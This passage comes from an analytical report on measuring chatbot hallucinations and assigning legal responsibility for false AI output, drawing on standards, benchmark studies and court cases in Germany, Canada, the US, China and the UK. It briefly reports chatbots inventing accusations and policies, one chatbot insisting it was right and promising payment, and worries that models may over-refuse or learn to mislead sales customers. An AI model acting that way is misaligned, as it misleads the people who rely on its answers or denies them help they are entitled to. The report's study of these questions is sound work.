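| AILuminate | Definitions of hazards, questions, scoring and who runs the test | Voluntary; no general test of factual error |
| Artificial Analysis index | Questions, settings, scoring and who runs the test | A private company's ranking |
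| NIST AI 600-1 | A definition of confabulation | Voluntary, published |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Advice on choosing, running and reporting tests | Voluntary; initial draft from January |
| NIST AI 800-3 | A method for estimating uncertainty | Voluntary, published |
| AITE | Data, scoring and who runs the test | Voluntary; image tasks only so far |
| ISO/IEC 23282 and 42119 | Evaluation and testing methods | In development in July |
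| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | Published; gives a presumption of conformity |
| EN 18229, Part 4 | Terms and requirements for accuracy | Project begun in August; no draft listed |
| AI Act, Article 15 | A duty to achieve and declare accuracy | Law, but applies only from December 2027 |

None of the official documents includes a set of questions for measuring factual errors in chatbots. Such sets exist only in academic and commercial tests, whose developers can change them at any time.

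### Construct validity in 445 benchmark papers

Adopting a poor benchmark as a standard would make it more influential, so it matters whether existing benchmarks measure what they are meant to, a property called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) assesses the construct validity of benchmarks presented in 445 articles from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. A team of 29 experts selected the articles from the conference proceedings and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from and how it scored the answers.

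Most articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About a quarter of the benchmarks relied on convenience samples of easily obtained material. For example, a maths benchmark taken from a no-calculator exam will contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so it is a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models.

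The reviewers made eight recommendations. The second column applies them to hallucination tests.

| Recommendation | For a hallucination test |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | State whether a true but unsupported claim is an error |
| Measure only that | Do not count a broken word limit as a hallucination |
| Use a representative set of tasks | Sample questions from the intended users |
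| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | List known faults in questions taken from TruthfulQA |
| Prepare for leakage into training data | Keep some questions secret and check for memorised ones |
| Compare models statistically | Give a margin of error for each difference |
| Analyse the errors | Read the wrong answers to see whether the model or the judge was at fault |
| Justify the test's validity | Check whether the score predicts errors in real use |

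The last recommendation takes the most work. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same property give similar results. Discriminant validity means that a test does not correlate too strongly with tests of other properties. If, across 20 models, two hallucination tests have a correlation of 0.4 with each other but each has a correlation of 0.7 with a maths test, both probably measure general ability more than any tendency to hallucinate.

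HalluHard and Vectara's leaderboard both measure hallucination but favour different models, so hallucination tests cannot be assumed to agree. A standard with a single "hallucination" score would hide such differences.

### Comparability, procurement and audit

HELM is good evidence that a shared test makes models easier to compare, since it produced results for almost every model on almost every core test. A standard would also help the hospital, which could require both developers to use the same definitions, settings and denominator.

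A purchasing rule, however, needs a margin of error. Suppose the hospital accepts a tool if no more than 20 of 1,000 independent claims are false, a limit of 2%. By chance, a tool with a true error rate of exactly 2% would fail about 44% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass about 3% of the time. A standard should state which of these mistakes matters more and how many claims a tester must check.

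The case for audits is also strong because, for example, outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurements of its own models. Article 15 will require providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy, but if two providers use different denominators, an auditor could confirm both figures and still not know which system was more accurate.

### Objections to a common standard

One objection is that companies would train their models to do well on the official test without reducing errors elsewhere. Secret questions, as in AITE and half of AILuminate, make this harder but also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes like those Haas and colleagues found in SimpleQA. A reasonable compromise is to keep questions secret while in use and publish them afterwards. Artificial Analysis did something similar when it dropped published questions from AA-Omniscience.

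Another objection is that one definition cannot suit every use. A hospital may need a test of faithfulness to the patient's record, while someone who asks a chatbot about history needs a test of factuality. NIST (2026) accepts that evaluation methods vary widely between applications, and designed its TEVV-Athlon framework for testers to adapt. This is a good argument against a single official hallucination score, but a weaker one against common reporting rules, because testers in both cases can state their denominator, settings and treatment of unsupported claims.

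Critics also worry that the companies being tested will control the standard. Google and Meta are members of MLCommons, and the practices in AI 800-2 reflect NIST's work with leading US AI organisations. NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received on the draft, so readers cannot tell what the companies asked for. Some groups released their own comments, including the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language* (2026) and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

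Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained that the public cannot see the agendas, minutes or membership of the committee writing Europe's AI standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called these significant issues in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and noted that harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights.

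Excluding the companies would deprive the committees of people who know how the systems work. Some checks also limit the companies' influence. National members and other stakeholders can comment on European drafts, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it, as the European Ombudsman records. But these checks come after the committee has made most of its choices, and under the faster procedure a valid objection may have to wait for the next version. Publishing the minutes and membership list would let outsiders see who had argued for a definition that made error rates look lower.

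## Arguments over who should answer for false statements

Suppose the tool that summarises records for hospital doctors generates a false statement that a patient has no allergies, and a doctor prescribes penicillin, to which the patient is allergic. The model builder can reply that it never saw the record, the tool's developer that it did not train the model, and the doctor that the summary looked complete. Who ought to answer for the error is a separate question from who is legally liable. The arguments depend on what each party could have known and done, and how much money or effort that would have taken.

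### The case for the model builder

Only the model builder controls training. It can also measure errors across all its users, while a developer sees one product and a doctor sees a few patients. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) makes the general case for holding chatbot makers accountable. Sandra Wachter, a law scholar quoted by the University of Oxford (2024), says that current incentives lead companies to reduce their liability and maximise profit instead of making the technology more truthful.

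*Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that companies could be held to. Lying is hard to prove because it involves an intention to deceive, so the standard instead prohibits "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, when AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise this. Copilot's claim that Francis was the current pope would probably qualify, because the same response gave the date of his death. A false statement would probably not qualify if it was based on a respected study that later turned out to be fraudulent.

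Evans and colleagues want certification bodies to test systems against the standard before release, and adjudication bodies to apply it to disputed statements afterwards. The standard could become stricter as the technology improves. It would apply to model builders, and the "principal" that deploys a system may also have to answer for its statements.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are less concerned with obvious hallucinations than with small errors that only an expert would notice. They call such output "careless speech". It is a response to a factual question that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven faults:

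- factual errors or inventions
- sources from a single viewpoint
- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references
- references that do not match the cited text
- inaccurate summaries of sources

Wachter and colleagues argue that millions of careless answers, each misinforming one reader, gradually erode shared knowledge, especially when later models train on those answers. They attribute the carelessness to the design decisions of the companies behind the models, not to the models themselves. They propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech. The duty would cover general models, specialised models and the commercial products built on them.

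The definition is hard to turn into an error rate. Taken literally, it includes answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, because the answer has no reference. Wachter and colleagues also accept that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an output is careless. A tester would have to score the seven faults separately and report how often raters agreed on each.

### Errors, truth and refusals

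Neither proposal requires a model to be free of errors, though critics object that no useful general model is. The critics are right about current models, and there are statistical reasons to expect some errors to remain. A harder problem is that a duty to minimise errors does not specify when a builder has done enough. The negligence standard handles this better because it compares a system with what was feasible at the time, but it could excuse every company if all their models repeat the same misconception.

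Someone must also decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues themselves warn in *Truthful AI* that political interests could capture the institutions that do this and use them for censorship and propaganda. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question session with the authors, one participant asked whether politicians and chief executives inspired by the paper might put more pressure on AI systems to hold false beliefs. People commenting on the paper's announcement also discussed having several rival evaluators. One feared that this would split the internet into camps, each with its own version of the truth. Someone suggested in reply that standards could be voluntary, with people choosing among evaluators.

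Wachter and colleagues likewise reject any single arbiter of truth, public or private. They want companies to use a wider range of sources and to align their models through open, democratic processes. That may help with disputed history, but voting is a poor way to determine the correct dose of a medicine. The risk of capture is much smaller for questions with well-documented answers, so a duty could start with those. People would still need a way to challenge the reference answers, since some may be wrong, as some in SimpleQA were.

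The third objection is that builders will make their models refuse too much, because a model that declines every question makes no false statements. Wachter and colleagues warn that a model's refusal to discuss genocide or violence against minorities can help erase those events from history. A fair measure of a builder's performance therefore has to count unwarranted refusals as well as errors.

A ban on falsehoods can also miss statements that mislead without being clearly false. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique of the proposal, lists emotional manipulation, implicit suggestion and falsehoods that are not quite negligent as examples of what the ban could miss. According to the critique, this gap would probably matter most when training rewards a model for misleading people. A sales chatbot, for example, could learn to mention only a product's good reviews.

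### The case for the developer

The developer decides what the model is for, which sources it receives and what happens when a record is incomplete. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of model. In HalluHard, turning on web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate.

The developer also controls the warnings. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a study of university chatbots built on commercial models, notes that an organisation using such a service can reword or remove the usual warning about mistakes. The researchers expected people to be less cautious with a chatbot that carried their own university's branding. If they are right, a developer can increase users' trust without making the answers more accurate.

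The main objection is that the developer cannot inspect or retrain someone else's model. Wachter and colleagues make this point about online platforms, which may be limited in how far they can prevent further false output when they host a model another company trained. A developer that discovers the model confuses two drugs can block the question or add a source, but may be unable to correct the underlying error.

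A developer can test a model's output without access to its internal workings. It can measure the error rate on its own documents and decide not to release the tool. The developer is in a weaker position if the model builder later changes the model without notice. The duty to test therefore makes sense only if the builder gives notice of changes or keeps the old version available while the developer repeats the test.

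### The case for the end user

Model builders generally warn users to check the output. According to Wachter and colleagues, Google told Gemini users to double-check responses and offered a button for doing so, but warned that the button could also make mistakes. The case for holding users responsible is strongest for professionals, because doctors and lawyers have the training and sources to verify an answer, and clients pay them for that judgment.

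The same companies also encourage people to rely on the answers. Microsoft described its Bing chatbot as "like having a research assistant", which suggests that users don't need to repeat all the research themselves, but its disclaimer told them to check the facts before making decisions.

Checking also takes time. Two postgraduates who checked ten research answers for HalluHard took about an hour per answer. A professional who verified every claim this thoroughly would often save no time by using the model. Opening the cited sources is also not always enough to verify an answer. In Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, the cited passages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers.

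### Whether people notice warnings and check answers

Most people know that generative AI makes mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US, 70% said it does so at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check the output at least some of the time, for instance by comparing it with other online sources.

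These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and someone who checks one answer in fifty could truthfully say "some of the time". Several of the researchers work for Google, which benefits from the idea that users check for themselves. Smaller studies suggest that checking is selective. In *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), an interview study, nine of the 11 participants decided whether to check ChatGPT's answers in detail based on how important the matter was to them. Only one described checking almost every answer. Another started checking only after noticing a false answer.

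Selective checking is sensible if people can tell which answers need it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, studied 192 people and found that they responded to hallucinations by adjusting their trust to the situation rather than distrusting the models altogether. They drew on experience, knowledge of the subject and intuition. Such judgment is least helpful on subjects people know little about, which is where they most need the model.

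The evidence on disclaimers is mixed. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* cites research suggesting that warnings help users detect hallucinations more often. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". Both findings can hold because warnings differ in wording and placement, and some errors are easier to spot than others.

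There are good reasons to doubt that a permanent warning keeps working:

- People may not see it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) reports that one of its authors used ChatGPT for months without ever seeing the full disclaimer, only a line in small type under each chat.
- People may stop reading it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment that added the same reminder to every piece of advice, cautions that any effect might fade in long-term use.
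- People may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises this as a possibility for statements such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete".

Kelley and colleagues asked people to highlight the parts of sample messages that they found helpful or unhelpful. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred advice to check the results and give feedback. Their preferences don't show which message would help them find more errors. To measure that, a tester could insert known errors into a product's answers, randomly vary the warning, and record who opens the sources and who corrects the errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research in which records of users' behaviour revealed overreliance that the task's final results did not.

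Professionals also miss errors, and some fail to check for them despite a duty to do so. Lawyers have relied on information that ChatGPT made up, despite its disclaimers, and at least one court has punished lawyers for this. Nobody knows how many other lawyers checked and found the mistakes.

These studies provide little evidence about whom people blame. Eight participants in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* used ChatGPT less for a task after it gave them false answers, but they could have done this whether they blamed the company or themselves. A researcher could ask people to assign blame for the same wrong prescription while varying whether the developer had tested the tool and whether the doctor had seen a warning. The answers would help predict how the public would react to a rule, but people can blame a party that had no practical way to prevent the error.

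### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Legal economists often argue that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whom Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Applying this to false statements means dividing the cost of each party's precaution by the number of false statements it prevents, then comparing the result with the harm from one false statement.

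In a hypothetical example, two products each give a million answers a year, and 10,000 of each product's answers contain a harmful false statement. One product is a medical chatbot for patients, and the average harm is €500. The other drafts letters for office staff about their own cases, and the average harm is €50.

| Product | Precaution | Yearly cost | False statements prevented | Cost of preventing one |
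|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot | Model builder trains the model further | €2,000,000 | 2,000 | €1,000 |
| Medical chatbot | Developer limits answers to approved guidelines | €600,000 | 6,000 | €100 |
| Medical chatbot | Patients look up every answer | €4,000,000 | 2,000 | €2,000 |
| Drafting tool | Model builder trains the model further | €2,000,000 | 2,000 | €1,000 |
| Drafting tool | Developer compares drafts with public sources | €600,000 | 1,000 | €600 |
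| Drafting tool | Staff read every draft carefully | €200,000 | 8,000 | €25 |

The developer of the medical chatbot should bear the duty, because only its precaution costs less than the harm. Patients would spend €4 worth of time checking each answer and still miss most errors. With the drafting tool, the duty should fall on the staff, who know their own cases and can check a draft in 20 cents' worth of time. The developer has no access to the facts in the letters.

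The table understates the case for holding the model builder responsible, because further training improves every product that uses the model. If it prevented 2,000 false statements in each of 50 products, the cost would fall to €20 per statement prevented, the lowest figure for either product, but 8,000 would remain in each. If the developer's guidelines still stopped 60% of those in the medical chatbot, they would prevent 4,800 at €125 each, well below the harm of €500. Careful reading would also remain worthwhile for the drafting tool, at about €31 per error. Using the principle to pick a single responsible party is therefore misleading, since several precautions can each be worth their cost.

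The right division also changes as models improve. If only 1,000 of the million drafts contained a false statement, the staff would still spend €200,000 on reading but would catch only 800 errors, at €250 each, which is five times the harm each error would cause. Asking users to check everything makes less sense as errors become rarer, and people are less likely to keep doing it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* predicts that mistakes will become more surprising as systems improve, while the warnings stay the same.

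The calculation also assumes that people take the precaution. If they carefully read only a quarter of drafts, the cost per error is still €25, but 8,000 false statements go uncaught instead of 2,000. The estimate should therefore include evidence of what users do, and that evidence weakens the case for relying on them when an error can cause serious injury.

### What each position needs from measurement

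A rule that holds model builders responsible requires an error rate for the model, measured on a representative sample of its uses and reported with its refusals. The negligence standard also requires evidence that a system available at the time could have recognised the falsehood. A tester could put the disputed statement to several comparable models in neutral terms, with and without web search. If most of them reject it, the error was probably avoidable.

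A rule for developers requires testing the finished product, because a low hallucination rate on general questions does not show that the hospital tool reports allergies correctly. The developer has to test the tool on records like the hospital's, with the settings and sources doctors will use, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. If doctors are supposed to catch the remaining errors, the test should include doctors working at their normal pace.

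A rule that makes end users responsible for false statements needs warnings about particular answers. A disclaimer on every answer does not help users choose which to check. If 10 of 1,000 answers are false, the disclaimer also appears on the 990 true ones. At that error rate, the detector in the earlier example would cut the number of answers to check from 1,000 to 107, but it would miss two of the ten errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm a missed error could cause, so a developer that expects users to rely on such warnings should publish how many answers its detector flags and how many errors it misses.

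## How courts and statutes assign responsibility

Courts have decided most disputes over false AI output under older laws on reputation, negligence and professional conduct. The results differ partly because the claims require different proof. Someone who only wants a false statement stopped may not have to prove fault, while someone who wants compensation usually has to prove both fault and harm.

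### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In January 2026, when a user typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, demanding money they had already paid and changing its name to avoid identification. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

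The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and pointed the lawyers to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims about the publisher and its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). PPC Land (2026) has published an English translation of the judgment.

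Under German law, a company can demand an end to false statements that damage its reputation without proving fault. Search engines are normally better protected. Because they only help people find what others have written, they have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court gave several reasons why this protection does not extend to AI Overviews:

- The overview answered the question in its own words, with its own structure and advice.
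- Some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google controls the system and can compare an overview with the pages behind it.
- People need search engines to find their way around the web, but they can manage without AI Overviews.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is not excused because others can disprove it. German courts already hold publishers liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

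Google also pointed to critical customer reviews. The court held that reviews by unknown users did not show that the accusations were true, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. It also held that Google had made the accusations its own by rewording the reviews. On this reasoning, faithfulness to a source may not be a defense when an overview repeats an unfounded accusation. The court gave freedom of expression less weight than usual because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they did not express anyone's conviction.

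The court left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only with a complaint, since the publisher had complained. The judgment therefore does not make Google liable for every error from the moment it appears. The court also refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the publisher had not shown that the claim was false.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. The theory may not survive, because the judgment is a preliminary injunction and was not final when the press reported it. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, Google has announced an appeal and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors".

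### The Berlin and Hamburg decisions

Four days after the Munich judgment, Regional Court Berlin II rejected a perfume company's claim against Google. Google's AI Overviews had named cheaper "scent twins" of the company's perfumes and linked to their sellers, which the company considered a misuse of its trademarks. The court held that users see these texts as a search format, not as Google's own advertising. Google does not sell perfume, and each statement was supported by a link to a search result.

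The Decoder describes this as the opposite conclusion. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), an analysis by a German law firm, argues more convincingly that the two rulings don't necessarily conflict. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and the overviews stayed close to the search results. That ruling therefore does little to help Google in a case about false accusations that appear in none of the sources.

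*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by Grünecker, another law firm, favours the Berlin approach. It warns that direct liability could lead providers to suppress too much. This concern is reasonable, because an overview that disappears whenever a company is criticised would also hide true complaints. The paper also cites an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content in support, but the code is not binding, and transparency rules don't settle who has to stop a false accusation.

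A Hamburg court had already taken a middle position. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), an AI Overview had invented harsh customer criticism of a company. Google ignored the company's request to remove it and could not produce sound sources for the criticism in court. In an injunction dated 29 September 2025, the court attributed the overview directly to Google but did not hold it liable for every error. Google had to act once the company had shown specifically that the statement was false. The ruling differs little in practice from the Munich one, since Google had received a complaint in both cases.

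### Air Canada and its chatbot's refund policy

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after purchase and refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Air Canada argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

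The tribunal in the Air Canada case handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a large language model. PYMNTS therefore goes too far in concluding that the ruling established that companies are liable for whatever their AI systems state on their behalf.

The decision is still a useful example of product-level responsibility. Only the airline knew its refund policy, and it could have tested the chatbot's answers against that policy before customers relied on them. A company can also limit the damage afterwards. In April 2025, a support bot at the coding company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and a co-founder publicly corrected it.

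### Walters v. OpenAI

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation, which was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the court's main reasons:

- **Meaning:** OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can be wrong, so a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact.
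- **Negligence:** Walters had not shown that OpenAI acted less carefully than a reasonable publisher. An expert witness for OpenAI had told the court that no other AI company was doing more to prevent errors of this kind.

Riehl never published the claim, and Walters testified that it had caused him no actual damage, so Walters could have lost even without the warnings.

The Georgia and Munich courts' views of warnings are hard to reconcile. Differences in the products and the law explain some of this, but the Georgia reasoning could apply far beyond this case. If a general warning always kept an answer from being defamatory, a company could escape liability for any false accusation by adding one sentence to its website. The evidence that people notice and act on such warnings is too mixed to justify that result. A better test would be whether the particular reader believed the answer, and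 it is relevant that Riehl did not publish it.

### A promise of compensation in Hangzhou

In a case before the Hangzhou Internet Court in China, a student asked a chatbot about a university campus and received inaccurate information. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued the chatbot's provider.

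Cai explains in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that the court dismissed the student's claim. An AI system is not a legal person, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider. The court also treated the chatbot as a service, for which the provider is liable only if it was at fault, rather than a product subject to strict liability. It found no fault because the provider had warned users about the chatbot's limits and had safeguards against hallucination. The student also had not shown actual harm.

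The facts explain much of the difference between the refusal to enforce the promise and the Air Canada ruling. A traveller has good reason to believe an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares, but a chatbot's offer during an argument to pay for its mistakes is a much weaker sign of what the company has agreed to.

### American claims against Google and Section 230

Two later lawsuits could test how broadly *Walters* applies. In October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware. According to Mondaq, he alleges that its chatbot falsely claimed he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

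If Wolf River can prove that its customers believed the claim and acted on it, its case would be stronger than Walters'. Mondaq advises other plaintiffs to collect the same kind of evidence and to show that the false statement was repeated after they notified the company.

American courts also have to decide whether Section 230 applies to AI output. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally cannot sue a social media platform for a user's defamatory post. But a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it and loses the protection.

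A model builder can argue that its chatbot only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's prompt. That argument is reasonable when the chatbot quotes a web page, but weak when it adds an accusation that no source contains, because nobody else provided that information. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection of Section 230, but his remark was not a ruling, and the question remains unsettled.

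A faithfulness test, which checks whether the pages the system retrieved support its output, could provide evidence on this point. If a page supports the damaging claim, the company has a stronger case that the claim is someone else's information. Otherwise, its best remaining argument is that the claim came from the training data, which outsiders can rarely check.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

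When lawyers submit cases that a language model has made up, courts hold the lawyers responsible. The High Court in London considered two such matters together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In the first, a housing dispute, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The court concluded that the barrister had either used AI or included the fake cases deliberately. In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research that the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

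The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but the court decided not to start them and referred both lawyers to their regulators.

This is the clearest case for holding the end user responsible, because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and has a duty not to mislead the court. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer but is an ordinary part of the job. The companies behind the AI tools were not parties, so the decision does not settle whether a lawyer or client could recover money from them.

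Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It contained more than 500 cases by late 2025. Most of the hallucinated material is invented citations, but the database also covers false quotations and misrepresented cases. Some cases involve people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of lawyers.

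The count cannot be turned into a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many court filings involve AI. It also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that an opponent pointed out before the judge had to deal with them. If judges became twice as good at spotting fake citations, the count would roughly double even though lawyers were making no more mistakes.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

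The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the evidence is too technical for the person to have a fair chance of proving this, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided they are likely.

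In the hospital example, the tool's developer is the manufacturer. The model is a component, so the model builder can also be liable if a defect in the model made the tool defective. Neither company can exclude this liability with a disclaimer, though warnings and instructions affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage. This table shows which harms from false statements it covers, assuming that a defect caused each harm.

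| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient has an allergic reaction after a tool omits an allergy | Yes, as personal injury |
| A chatbot's false instructions destroy a family's photo collection | Yes, as loss of private data |
| The same instructions destroy a company's accounts | No, because the data are for professional use |
| A traveller overpays because of an invented refund policy | No, because the loss is purely financial |
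| An AI Overview falsely accuses a publisher of fraud | No, because damage to reputation is not on the list |

This directive would therefore not have covered the claims in Munich and British Columbia. The claimants would still have had to rely on national laws on reputation, contracts or negligence.

Even for physical injuries, it is uncertain whether a false sentence makes software defective. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that inaccurate advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. A model builder could argue that a chatbot's wrong advice is also just information. The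 injured person could reply that a newspaper only carries the advice, while the software generates it and the fault lies in how it does so. The second argument seems stronger for a medical tool, whose purpose is to produce accurate summaries.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, seeing no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still follow each country's rules.

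### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply to companies before anything goes wrong. Its terms differ from those used here. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system professionally. The developer of the hospital's tool is therefore a provider, and the hospital is the deployer.

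| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform developers about its abilities and limits |
| The tool's developer | Provider of an AI system | For a high-risk system, manage risks, achieve and declare accuracy, and monitor the system in use |
| Hospital | Deployer | For a high-risk system, follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee it, and report risks |

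The duties in the last two rows will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Whether the tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. For example, it would be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. A hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk tool generally takes on the provider's duties.

This division resembles the argument that each party should do what it is best placed to do. The developer can test the tool, and the hospital can give doctors time to check the summaries. But the Act does not give an injured patient a claim for compensation. In LG München I, the court set the Act aside because, beyond the publisher's rights under other laws, it would have offered only a complaint to a supervisory authority.

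The Act can still matter in a compensation claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. For example, a developer might declare that its tool misstates allergies in 0.1% of records, while an independent test of 2,000 records finds 20 errors, or 1%. A patient harmed by such an error could use the test as evidence that the tool lacked the declared accuracy.

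### Complaints about false personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase wrong data. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about the person.

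A second, more serious complaint was filed in Norway in March 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search, but noyb argued that the false data could remain inside the model.

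To investigate the complaints, a tester can ask for the man's biography many times, with and without search, and record how often the accusation appears. If it never appears, the company has probably stopped people from reading it, but the tester cannot tell whether the model still contains it. A regulator would first have to decide whether the law requires correct output or a corrected model.

Data protection law also protects only individuals. The Munich publisher could not rely on it because companies have no rights under the GDPR.

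### Evidence of reasonable care

None of the courts relied on a measured error rate in their reported reasoning. In *Walters*, the evidence of care was an expert's comparison of OpenAI's efforts with those of the rest of the industry. In Hangzhou, it was the provider's warnings and safeguards. This evidence shows what the companies did to prevent errors, but not how well it worked.

Industry practice is also an uncertain standard. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI could similarly have led its industry and still have been careless. A better comparison would be to have several chatbots summarise the same 500 legal complaints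 and count the false accusations against named people. The developer of a chatbot that made 5 such errors would have a much stronger claim to reasonable care than the developer of one that made 50.

An average error rate is less useful once someone has complained about a particular statement. Google told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That may be true, but it doesn't help a publisher whose customers keep seeing the same accusation. The Munich court granted the injunction even though the original texts no longer appeared, because Google had not made a binding promise to stop and could not rule out their return.

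A company could measure the risk of a false accusation by repeating the search. If 100 independent searches produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 searches a year would show about 300 people a false accusation. The company would need about 3,000 searches with no false accusation to lower the upper limit to 0.1%, and it would have to vary the wording and repeat the test after each change to the model.
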